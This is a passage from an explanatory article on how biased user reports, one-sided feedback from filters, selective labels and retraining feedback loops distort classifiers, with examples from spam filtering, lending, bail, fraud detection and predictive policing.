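A constant c is convenient but usually unrealistic. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that a medical record lists a disease only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on the severity of the symptoms and the patient's social and economic position. Similarly, *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) notes that in transaction records where the only labels are confirmed frauds, highly active users are more likely to get a label than less active ones.

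When c varies, the classifier can rank items in the wrong order. Suppose 2% of messages in private chats are harmful and recipients report 10% of those, while 1% of messages in public groups are harmful and recipients report 40%.

| | Private chats | Public groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of harmful messages reported | 10% | 40% |
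| Reports | 200 | 400 |
| Apparent rate of harm | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Private chats contain twice as much harm as public ones but produce half as many reports, so a harmful message is only a quarter as likely to be reported in private. A classifier that can distinguish the two settings will learn to score public messages higher, and dividing every score by the same constant won't change the order. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that the equation above still holds when the reporting rate varies from item to item, so the ranking flips when reporting rates differ by a larger factor than rates of harm, as they do here.

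Uneven reporting can preserve the ranking while making differences look larger than they are. Bekker and Davis discuss the case where the most obvious positives are also the most likely to be labeled, as when patients with more symptoms are more likely to receive a diagnosis. Similarly, if private chats were twice as harmful as public groups, and recipients reported 40% of the harm in private chats but only 10% in public groups, private chats would look eight times as harmful. The ranking can reverse when harm is reported less often where it is more common. BlenderBot came close to this in its adversarial conversations, which had four times the rate of inappropriate messages but almost the same rate of flags.

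A service can't estimate the reporting rates and correct for them from its own data alone, because very different situations can produce the same reports. Fifty true reports out of 100,000 messages could mean that 1% of messages are harmful and users report 5% of those. They could equally mean 0.5% and 10%, or 5% and 1%. Bekker and Davis explain that the data can't separate a rare class from a rarely labeled one without further assumptions. When the reporting rate varies from item to item, the same ambiguity applies to each type of item. Bekker and colleagues note that it is then impossible to know whether a message lacks a label because it is probably harmless or because people seldom report messages like it.

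A service can estimate c, the share of positive items that get reported, if it can identify a group of items that are all positive. For example, if it knows that a particular text is a scam, and recipients reported 100 of the 2,000 copies they saw, then c is about 5% for that scam. This might be a reasonable guess for similar scams, but probably not for threats between former partners, where the recipient may be afraid to report. If the service knows how reporting varies, it can reweight its labels to compensate.

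### Counting silence as agreement

Many services ask users only to correct mistakes, as Gmail does with its "Report spam" and "Not spam" buttons. When a service treats every uncorrected decision as correct, its training labels mix the truth with the old classifier's output. If users correct a share r of the errors and make no mistakes of their own, the remaining share, 1 − r, goes back into training labelled as correct.

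Suppose a classifier makes 400 errors on 10,000 items and users correct 5% of those errors. The service collects 20 corrections and, because it reads silence as confirmation, records the other 380 errors as correct. Its new training labels are wrong 3.8% of the time, hardly better than the old classifier's 4%. Measured against these labels, the old classifier appears to be 99.8% accurate. When the correction rate is this low, a new model trained on the labels mostly learns to copy the old one. Reading silence as confirmation is fairly harmless if users correct nearly every error, as they might when they have to approve each invoice before paying it, or if the classifier makes so few errors that the uncorrected ones don't matter.

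Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen give an early account of this problem at Gmail in *The War Against Spam*. Gmail relied heavily on users' reports to train its filter, but many users rarely or never reported spam, and some read their mail in other programs, where Google's buttons did not appear. Users also labeled only the filter's mistakes, so Google had to find its own examples of correct decisions. The obvious source was the mail that nobody had corrected. But if fewer than half the recipients of a new type of spam reported it, most copies could enter the training data as good mail.

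If users report 5% of spam and unreported messages are labeled "good", a new campaign of 1,000 near-identical spam messages would produce 50 "spam" labels and 950 "good" ones. A filter that follows the majority would learn that the campaign is legitimate. A larger campaign wouldn't correct the error, because the proportion of wrong labels would stay the same.

Taylor and colleagues thought the problem was even worse for legitimate mail marked as spam, because many users hardly ever looked in their spam folder. Sorting the folder by spam score could have helped users find these mistakes, but it would also have helped spammers who test their messages on their own accounts. Taylor and colleagues say Google used "a number of heuristics" to choose safer training examples, but they don't give details or measure how well the heuristics worked. Gmail has changed a lot since then, but any service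 that collects only corrections has to solve the same problem.

When a user sees an item and doesn't respond, how much the silence reveals depends on how often that user reports. Suppose a delivered message looks 40% likely to be spam. If its recipient reports 90% of the spam they see, silence should lower that estimate to about 6%, so treating it as agreement that the message isn't spam is nearly right. If the recipient reports only 5%, silence should lower the estimate to just under 39%, and treating it as agreement is badly wrong.

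In *SURF*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these two types of user automatically. They built on Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for combining the answers of several fallible people. That method estimates the true labels from everyone's answers, uses those estimates to work out how often each person makes each kind of mistake, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. It assumes that people answer independently, which fails if silence counts as agreement, because every silent user then appears to have chosen the classifier's answer.

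SURF therefore adds an estimate of how "busy" each user is, meaning how often they let a label pass without checking it. If the classifier is right with probability p and a user is busy with probability ε, the user will appear to agree with probability

ε + (1 − ε)p

Suppose the other users' answers suggest the classifier was right on 60% of the items Alice and Bob received. If Alice appears to agree 60% of the time, she is probably checking everything, so her silence is good evidence. If Bob appears to agree 96% of the time, solving the equation gives ε = 90%, and his silence should count for very little.

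Lockhart and colleagues tested this in a simulation. A simulated classifier that was wrong 25%, 50% or 75% of the time labelled 1,000 handwritten digits at a time. Each digit then went to 5, 10 or 15 simulated users, who sometimes made mistakes and, when busy, returned the classifier's label unchanged. All the methods did well when nobody was busy. As users became busier, the standard methods became less accurate, especially when the classifier was poor, while SURF's accuracy fell only slightly. SURF did worse than the other methods when users made many mistakes and the classifier made few, possibly because it estimated the users' busyness badly.

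This is reasonable evidence that counting silence as agreement can ruin otherwise sound methods, but weaker evidence that SURF would work in a real service. Every user in a given run was equally busy, so the experiments didn't test whether SURF can tell a diligent user from a careless one, which is its main purpose. Busyness also didn't depend on the item, whereas real users are more likely to respond to some items than to others. SURF also needs several people to see the same item, which is plausible for a team that shares an inbox. But a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so there are no other readers' responses to help determine whether that person was satisfied or just closed the window.

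### Too few labels, or the wrong ones

Apart from any bias, there may be too few reports to train on, even if every report is accurate. The hypothetical messaging service gets 50 true reports a day from 100,000 messages, and the table below shows how that number falls when harm is rarer or users report less of it. The lower response rate, 0.1%, is near the bottom of the published range.

| Base rate of harm | Share of harmful messages reported | True reports per day | Time to collect 1,000 |
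| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 50 | 20 days |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 2.7 years |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.5 | 5.5 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 274 years |

A thousand examples is not a lot for a classifier that has to recognise many kinds of harm in many languages. The shortage is worst for rare harms, which may include the most serious ones.

More traffic solves this problem. A service a hundred times as large would collect its first thousand reports in under five hours in the best of these cases and in 2.7 years in the worst. But more traffic doesn't reduce the bias, because it multiplies approvals and complaints by the same number. In the earlier example, 10,000 answers brought 90 approvals and 50 complaints, so 64% of responses were approvals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 72%. With a million answers and 14,000 responses, the interval narrows to between 63.5% and 65.1%,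 but the true figure is still 90%.

The same thing happens to training labels when silence counts as "no". At a reporting rate of 5%, the hypothetical service labels 50 harmful messages correctly each day and labels the other 950 harmless. With a hundred times the traffic, it would label 5,000 correctly and 95,000 wrongly. The additional reports would help a classifier learn more detailed patterns in what users report, but these match patterns in harm only if harmful messages are all equally likely to be reported.

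## What happens when the classifier hides the items it could learn from?

Until now, the hypothetical messaging service has delivered every message, so recipients could have reported all the harmful ones. Once the service installs a filter, recipients can't report the messages it blocks.

Colleges have the same problem as the lenders described earlier. They see grades only for the students they admit, as Bechavod and Roth (2022) point out in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*. Sometimes the decision also changes the outcome. In *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification*, van der Hoeven, Fusco and Cesa-Bianchi (2021) give the example of health officials who predict a disease outbreak and vaccinate the local population. If no outbreak follows, the officials can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the vaccine worked.

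Fraud detection usually has the opposite gap. Investigators check the transactions that the classifier flags, and nobody inspects most of the others.

| Decision-maker | Decision that produces a label | Mistake that stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | Deliver the message | Blocking a good message |
| Lender | Approve the loan | Refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Bail judge | Release the defendant | Jailing someone who would have returned to court |
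| Fraud detector | Flag the transaction | Passing a fraudulent transaction |

When a spam filter delivers a message and the recipient judges it, the service learns whether the filter should have delivered or blocked it. The service doesn't learn this if the filter blocks the message. Bechavod and Roth note that a wrong rejection still causes harm even though the classifier receives no feedback on it.

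### Better filters get fewer labels

Suppose the messaging service's new filter blocks 80% of the 1,000 harmful messages sent each day. Recipients see the other 200 and report 5% of them, so the service gets 10 true reports a day instead of 50. Collecting 1,000 true reports now takes 100 days instead of 20.

The mistaken reports don't fall with the true ones. The service was getting about 40 of these a day, all about harmless messages, and it still delivers nearly all of those. The better the filter, the smaller the share of reports that are right:

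| Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages delivered per day | True reports per day | Mistaken reports per day | Share of reports that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| 80% | 200 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 95% | 50 | 2.5 | 40 | 6% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 1% |

If a filter blocks 99% of harmful messages, a reviewer would read about 80 mistaken reports for every true one. Users would be behaving exactly as before, but the reviewer could easily conclude that they had become careless.

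The remaining true reports are still valuable because they all concern messages that got past the filter, so they show what it misses. But they don't show whether the filter was right to block the messages it did. They are also a poor measure of progress, since their number could fall because the filter improved or because users report less often.

### Which mistakes get corrected

Suppose 1,000 messages a day come from small online shops, and 90% of them are legitimate. The filter starts with five labeled examples and blocks the whole class if more than half are spam. Three of the five happen to be spam, so the filter estimates that 60% of the class is spam and blocks it. From then on, it hides 900 legitimate messages a day. Recipients can't label messages they never see, so the estimate stays at 60%.

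If 10% of the messages in a class are spam, the chance of drawing at least three spam messages in a sample of five is about 0.9%. But a filter that sorts mail into thousands of classes would wrongly block about nine of every 1,000 classes like this one.

Suppose the filter makes the opposite mistake with a class that is 90% spam. Only two of its first five examples are spam, so the filter estimates that 40% of the class is spam and delivers everything. Recipients see 900 spam messages a day and report 45 of them. As long as the service accounts for unreported spam, it will discover the mistake within days.

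Both classes began with an unlucky sample, but the filter will correct its estimate only for the second. Over time, it corrects only the estimates that were too favourable, so its remaining errors are mostly items it should not have blocked.

Exploration, which means deliberately showing some items the classifier would otherwise hide, is the obvious remedy, but it can be slow. If the filter lets through 1% of the messages from online shops, or 10 a day, a response rate of 5% produces half a label a day, so collecting 100 labels takes 200 days. Twenty labels would usually be enough to distinguish a class that is 10% spam from one that is 60% spam, but collecting them would still take 40 days.

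This assumes that recipients respond to good messages as well as bad ones. If they have only a report button, the 200 spam messages among the 2,000 that the filter lets through in 200 days would produce about 10 reports. If the class really were 60% spam, there would be about 60. The service could still distinguish the two cases, but only if it counted the messages it showed and knew roughly how often users report spam.

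### Apple tasting

How often should a filter let through items that it would rather block? Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied this question with a model of someone who can find out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. The learner in their model sorts T apples, one at a time:

1. An apple arrives, and the learner sees its features but not whether it is good.
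2. The learner either tastes the apple or throws it away.
3. If it tastes the apple, it learns whether the apple was good. If it throws the apple away, it learns nothing.

Tasting a rotten apple or throwing away a good one counts as a mistake, even if no feedback reveals it. For a spam filter, tasting an apple means delivering a message.

Their solution can use any learning method that would work if it received every label. When this method would throw an apple away, the learner sometimes tastes it anyway, at random. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the probability of doing this falls over time.

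Suppose that with every label available, the ordinary method would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and throw away at most M₋ good ones. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate what Helmbold and colleagues proved, which is that the learner's expected number of mistakes is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

(The plus sign refers to apples that the learner accepted. These correspond to spam that the filter delivered, which are false negatives in the terms used for spam filters above.)

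To see where the second term comes from, suppose the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with a fixed probability p. These tastings cause at most pT mistakes. The learner also has up to M₋ errors to discover among the apples it would discard, and it discovers one only by tasting a good apple. It therefore throws away about 1/p good apples before each discovery, or up to about M₋/p in total. Raising p increases the first number of mistakes and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which makes each equal to √(T × M₋).

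For example, let T be 100,000 and M₋ be 10. The best p is 1%, and the bound allows up to 1,000 mistakes from extra tastings and another 1,000 from good apples thrown away. With every label available, the learner would have thrown away only 10 good apples. The proportion of mistakes falls as the number of apples grows. With 10 million apples, the best p is 0.1%, and the bound allows up to 20,000 of these mistakes, or 0.2% of the apples instead of 2%.

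In the model, every tasting produces a label, but most users who see a message don't respond. If only a share r of the messages shown get a label and the filter ignores the rest, then by the same reasoning each discovery takes 1/(pr) messages, and the second term of the bound becomes 2√(T × M₋/r). At a response rate of 5%, that term is about 4.5 times as large, so the 2,000 mistakes become almost 9,000. The best exploration rate p also rises, from 1% to about 4.5%.

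Nobody knows M₋ in advance, and a service has no fixed T, but Van der Hoeven and colleagues give a schedule that needs neither. When their algorithm classifies a message as spam with confidence, it still delivers the message with probability γ/√n, but never more than one half. Here n is the number of messages it has classified as spam so far, and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With γ = 1, it would deliver 10% of such messages after the first hundred, 1% after ten thousand, and 0.1% after a million.

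### Why some exploration is unavoidable

Even a cleverer learner can't avoid most of these mistakes. Suppose 10,000 apples arrive in 100 batches, each containing 100 apples of a single kind, and at most one kind is good. A learner that tastes one apple of each kind will bite into about 100 rotten apples. A learner that skips a kind will throw away 100 good apples if that kind is good. Choosing at random doesn't help much, because for each kind the learner will either probably taste an apple, which is probably rotten, or probably skip the kind and risk throwing away a whole batch of good apples.

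Raman and colleagues use a more general version of this argument to prove that when only one of an unlimited number of kinds of apple is good, an adversary can force any learner to make at least √T/8 mistakes on average, or 12.5 for 10,000 apples. Their best learner makes at most 1 + 2√T mistakes, or 201 for the same number of apples. If the learner received every label, it would need only one mistake to identify the good kind, however many apples arrived.

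If instead every kind is good except one, the learner can taste everything until it finds the rotten kind, so it makes only one mistake. The spam filter has the same asymmetry. One-sided feedback does little harm when the classifier accepts most things by default, since its mistakes are then visible, but it does much more harm when good items are rare among the things the classifier rejects, as good messages in a spam folder usually are.

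These guarantees rely on randomness, and until recently nobody knew whether a learner could do without it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that it can. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules for sorting apples. Each time it throws away an apple that a rule labels good, it gives that rule more weight. It tastes an apple when the remaining rules that label it good have enough combined weight, and if the apple is rotten, it discards those rules. The learner can't ignore a good kind of apple forever, because the rules that label it good gain weight until the learner tastes one.

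When one of the candidate rules is always right, a deterministic learner makes only slightly more mistakes in the worst case than a randomised one. The gap is much wider when even the best rule makes errors, as any rule for sorting real email would. If the best rule makes k errors over T items, then for the harder problems a randomised learner makes roughly k + √T mistakes, while a deterministic one can make roughly √(kT). For a million items and k = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 2,000 mistakes against 32,000. Real mail is rarely the worst case, but these results suggest that a filter with noisy labels should do at least some of its exploration at random.

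### How well does it work on spam?

In *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), Sculley compared several approaches for cases such as spam filters whose users never open the spam folder. One-sided feedback could severely harm the performance of the Perceptron, a simple classifier that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. This is likely because the only mistakes it gets feedback on are spam messages that it delivered, so every correction makes it more likely to label messages as spam.

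The apple tasting method solved this problem, but Sculley found that it could request more labels than necessary. Two alternatives did significantly better in the experiments. The first was an existing method that requests labels selectively, usually for items whose scores are near the threshold, where a label is most informative. The second was a classifier trained to separate the two classes by a wide margin, used without any deliberate exploration. Sculley found this second result somewhat surprising.

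A margin-based classifier can learn from correct decisions as well as mistakes. If it delivers a good message that it scored as barely acceptable, it adjusts its weights to score similar messages as more clearly good. These adjustments offset those from delivered spam, so the classifier is less likely to mark more and more messages as spam. Sculley describes this as a form of implicit active learning, because the classifier gets labels for borderline messages by delivering them.

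However, Jiang and colleagues prove that a greedy learner, which retrains on every label it receives but never explores, can make the same mistake forever. In their example, 10% of items belong to a group that shares no features with the other 90%. The learner should accept this smaller group, which is only just above the cutoff. It starts with a random sample of labeled items from both groups, accepts whatever it estimates to be above the cutoff, and retrains after each round.

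Suppose the learner is a lender whose first sample contains 25 applicants from the smaller group. The group's average return is 0.2 points above the cutoff, and individual returns vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 returns has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, so the sample average has a 16% chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the lender refuses everyone in the group. It keeps receiving repayment records from the other 90% of applicants, but these contain no information about the people it refuses, so its estimate for them never changes and its total loss from refusing them keeps growing.

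This proof doesn't contradict Sculley's results, because it assumes that the two groups have nothing in common. Most legitimate messages share words, senders or formatting with messages that the filter delivers, so labels for the delivered messages can correct how it classifies the rest. Jiang and colleagues say that their example could arise when two parts of a population overlap only slightly in their features. This might happen with messages in a language that few of the filter's users speak. The filter could block nearly all of these messages and still have very high overall accuracy on a large test set.

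Jiang and colleagues propose accepting an item if its estimated value plus an allowance for uncertainty is above the cutoff. The allowance is large for items unlike any the learner has labels for, and shrinks as the learner accepts more of them. The lender would therefore keep approving applicants from the smaller group until it had enough evidence to be confident that they were bad risks. This rule directs exploration to the items the learner has the least information about, while the apple tasting rule also directs some exploration to items the learner has already seen many times.

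They also analyse a simpler policy that accepts everyone for an initial period, then trains the model only once on the results. This policy may need on the order of 1/ε³ rounds to reduce the average loss to ε, compared with about 1/ε² for their method. Halving the target loss would therefore require eight times as many rounds instead of four. Their method also performed better than several common alternatives on benchmark datasets. However, a service using it would have to accept some items it expected to be bad, which is harder to justify for threats or malware than for loans.

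### Why accuracy on labeled items misleads

A service that checks only what it delivered can't detect that it is blocking too much. Suppose the messaging service blocks 800 harmful messages a day and no harmless ones. It delivers 99,200 messages, of which 200 are harmful, so 99.8% are harmless. If it also blocks 900 harmless messages from online shops, it delivers 98,300 messages, and 99.8% of those are still harmless.

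Evaluation is even harder when people made the earlier decisions, because they may have used information that the data doesn't include. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues consider judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never finds out whether that defendant would have returned for trial. Suppose two defendants have identical records, and the judge jails only the one who seems agitated in court. A model trained on the released defendants would learn that people with this record are fairly safe and recommend releasing both. A researcher who filled in the jailed defendant's missing outcome using similar released defendants would make the same mistake and conclude that the model was right.

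Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid this with a method called contraction, which compares lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail to return to court. To test a model, a researcher removes the 200 defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 900. This leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released. If only 84 of them failed to return, the model would have done better than the strict judge.

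The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 900 people. The method works even if the judges used information that the model doesn't have, but it needs the two judges to receive similar cases, which is plausible if the court assigns cases at random. It also can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. If no judge releases more than 90% of defendants, the researcher can't learn what would happen at 95%. And if the most lenient judge heard only a few cases, the results will be imprecise.

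If every judge jails a certain type of defendant, even the most lenient judge provides no outcomes for that type. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data includes everything the decision-makers knew. They suggest that where experts decide consistently, and there is reason to think this reflects expertise, a model can learn from their decisions instead of the missing outcomes. This is sensible if the experts are right, but the model will also learn any prejudice they share. De-Arteaga and colleagues allow for this by also offering their approach as a way to evaluate models when nobody knows whether the experts' agreement is correct.

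If a service applies the same spam filter threshold to everyone, it has no looser filter to compare the results with. It could create one for some randomly chosen users, but they would receive more spam.

### Fraud alerts

Suppose a bank processes 100,000 card payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its investigators have time to check 100. They check the 100 payments with the highest scores and find 40 frauds. The bank now knows that 40% of its alerts were right, but it doesn't know that it missed 60 frauds among the 99,900 payments that nobody checked. Cardholders will dispute some of the missed frauds when they read their statements, but those labels arrive late and leave out any that cardholders don't notice.

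Unlike a message filter, this system keeps getting labels as it improves. The investigators still check 100 payments a day, and a better classifier will send them more real fraud. But the payments they label are very unusual. Fraud makes up 40% of the alerts but only 0.1% of all payments, and even the harmless payments among the alerts looked suspicious. If the bank trains only on these, the classifier will have few examples of ordinary payments to learn from. It also won't learn about a new type of fraud that gets low scores, because no investigator will check those payments.

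Insurers choose which claims to investigate, and tax authorities choose which returns to audit, in much the same way. Cook (2016) used simulations in *ROC curves and nonrandom data* to examine what happens when these organizations test a classifier on the cases they chose. Cook measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

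In one set of simulations, the classifier had an AUC of 0.830 on a random sample of cases. When Cook tested it on only the 500 highest-scoring cases out of 1,000, its AUC fell to 0.719. This selection left out the cases that the classifier was most confident were negative, which were the easiest to rank correctly.

If a different classifier chose the cases, the error could be in the opposite direction. Cook simulated a second classifier that was just as accurate but used unrelated information, and used it to choose the 500 cases. The original classifier's AUC on these cases rose to 0.936. The chosen cases all had high risk scores from the second classifier, so those that turned out to be negative usually had very low scores from the original one, which made them easy to identify as negative.

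This could easily mislead an insurer that has used one fraud classifier for years and wants to compare it with a new one that is equally accurate but relies on different signals. If the insurer tests both on the claims that the old classifier selected for investigation, the old one will score about 0.72 and the new one about 0.94, although both would score 0.83 on a random sample. The insurer would replace its classifier and see no improvement. If the new classifier shares some of the old one's signals, the test can instead make it look worse than it is. In one of Cook's simulations, where the two classifiers' scores had a 0.5 correlation, the new one's AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.683.

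## When does retraining amplify an error, and when does it correct it?

Most services can't review everything, so they often use what their reviewers found last time to decide where to look next. Suppose a service has two groups of users, A and B, and 10% of the items from each group are harmful. Its reviewers can check 100 items per round. In the first round they happen to check 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and they find 6 harmful items in A and 4 in B. The simplest model of where harm occurs is a count of the harmful items found in each group. The service updates these counts after every round and uses them to split the next 100 reviews.

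| Rule for splitting the next reviews | Reviews of A and B | Effect on the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to finds | 60 and 40 | It persists |
| All to the group with more finds | 100 and 0 | It grows |
| In proportion to finds per review | 50 and 50 | It disappears |

Reviewers found 6 harmful items in group A and 4 in group B, but A's count is higher only because they checked 60 of its items and 40 of B's. If the service splits the next 100 reviews in proportion to these counts, A gets 60 again, the reviewers find 6 and 4 again, and nothing changes. If the service sends all 100 reviews to A because its count is higher, the reviewers will find about 10 harmful items in A and none in B, which will seem to confirm the decision. If the service instead divides each group's count by its number of reviews, it gets 10% for both and splits the reviews equally.

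Whether the error grows depends on how strongly the service reacts to a difference in finds. Suppose the groups have equal rates of harm, and each group's share of reviews is proportional to its latest finds raised to the power k. With k = 1, A's share stays at 60%. With k = 2, it rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over the next three rounds, and with k = 0.5 it falls to 55%, 52.5% and 51%. The error therefore grows if k is above 1, persists if k is 1, and shrinks if k is below 1.

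These figures ignore chance, which can make even the best of the three rules fail. Reviewers have about a 1.5% chance of finding nothing harmful in 40 reviews of group B, and a service that followed the rule strictly would then stop reviewing B for good. Some exploration, such as a guaranteed minimum number of reviews for each group, prevents this.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse the same problem for police patrols. A department has one officer and two neighbourhoods, and uses the crimes the officer discovers to decide where to send the officer next. They represent the department's records as an urn of red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day has three steps:

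1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the matching neighbourhood.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The two groups of users fit this model if each draw stands for one review and the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones. When the rates of harm are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level, which follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. The average level is 60%, so the original error persists on average, but B has a 25% chance of ending up with more reviews than A. The outcome depends on the starting numbers and early luck, so it is not evidence about the actual rates of harm.

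When the crime rates of two neighbourhoods differ even slightly, the one with the higher rate eventually gets almost all the visits. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% and 11%, and the second neighbourhood's share of visits approaches 100% with probability 1.

This result describes the infinitely long run, which can take a very long time to approach. If A's rate is 10%, B's is 11%, and the urn starts with 6 balls for A and 4 for B and never loses any, B would receive 90% of the reviews only after about 12 trillion finds, ignoring chance. If the service instead counts only the latest round's finds, and has enough reviewers for chance to average out, B reaches 90% in 28 rounds. A system that discards old data can therefore run away much faster than one that keeps everything. This is a problem because engineers often discard old data to keep a model up to date with changes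 in the world.

A second source of labels helps a lot if it doesn't depend on where the reviewers look. In policing, residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose these reports reflect the true rates and count as much as the officer's discoveries. If the two rates are equal, the initial 60/40 error disappears in the long run. If they are 10% and 11%, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives A 46.4% of the visits, although it has 47.6% of the crime. Reports can't remove the distortion entirely, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but they remove most of it in this case.

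Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't require access to the inside of the model. Before retraining, the department should discard a larger share of the discoveries from places where the system was more likely to send an officer. If A gets 60% of the visits, the department keeps each discovery in A with a probability of 40% and each discovery in B with a probability of 60%. In the example with two groups of users, 6 finds and 4 finds both become 2.4 on average, so the difference disappears. This discards about half of the finds. It also assumes that officers who visit a neighbourhood discover crime in proportion to how much there is, and the researchers acknowledge that their solutions might not work if this is false.

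### What happened in real police forces

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software, to see where it would have sent officers each day in 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

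This is good evidence that biased records lead to biased predictions, but it doesn't demonstrate a feedback loop, because the predictions had no effect on the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a separate simulation, which assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted places widened over time.

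Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their simulations. In an urn model of Oakland's two most heavily recorded areas, every patrol eventually went to the area with more records, although estimated rates of drug use justified sending only 56.7% there. Their correction brought the share close to the right level. They also ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's algorithm, and its predictions varied wildly from run to run. With the correction, the predictions centered on the right ratio but were still noisy.

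The main critics, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, object in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most systems of this kind learn from crimes the public reports, such as burglary, and not from drug arrests. Two of the three had a commercial interest as co-founders and directors of PredPol. Lum replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, that the Oakland data also included reports that didn't lead to an arrest, and that communities differ in how much they report. She also points out that the feedback simulation doesn't rely on accurate estimates of drug use. It does, however, rely on police finding more crime wherever the algorithm sends them.

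Brantingham and colleagues also analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol, chosen by PredPol's algorithm on some days and by a police analyst on others. The ethnic mix of people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two sets of days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analyst's, but the algorithm's areas also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

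In the trial, replacing an analyst with this algorithm didn't noticeably change whom the police arrested. The trial can't show whether repeated retraining amplifies errors, because it compared the algorithm with people who might have had the same biases, and because the algorithm learned from reported crimes rather than arrests. The doubling of arrests is a reason for caution about systems that learn from arrests, since those arrests would have become training data. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted for such systems.

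*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates three systems using real crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but it could subside when the pattern of new crimes shifted police attention elsewhere, and then intensify again. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, which found that predictions in the United States were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. Those predictions were real rather than simulated, but the gap could have come from the original records even if retraining did not amplify it.

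### When predictions change the outcome

In the example with two groups, 10% of items are harmful whatever the service predicts. In other settings, the prediction changes the outcome. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, the borrower becomes more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the effects of repeatedly retraining a model in such settings.

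Suppose users in group A behave worse when the service treats them with suspicion, so that if the model predicts a rate of harm p, the actual rate is 5% + 0.5p. A model that starts by predicting 20% produces an actual rate of 15%. Retrained on that data, it predicts 15%, and the actual rate falls to 12.5%. After another round of retraining, the actual rate is 11.25%, and it approaches 10% as retraining continues. A prediction of 10% produces a rate of 10%, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, meaning the model is the best one for the data that its own use generates.

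Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. If suspicion deters harm strongly, so that the actual rate is 25% − 1.5p, where p is the predicted rate, the stable point is still 10%. But a model that starts at 12% will predict 7%, 14.5%, 3.25% and 20.1% in the next four rounds, moving further from 10% each time. In general, if the actual rate is a + bp, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by b. The error shrinks if b is between −1 and 1 and grows outside that range. If b is 1 and a is zero, every prediction comes true, and any error in the first model persists.

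Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. Training minimises the loss, which is a penalty for errors. The curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply it rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data changes. In the group A example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth and to curve upwards everywhere. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any of these conditions fails. The loss of a neural network generally doesn't curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem doesn't cover most modern classifiers.

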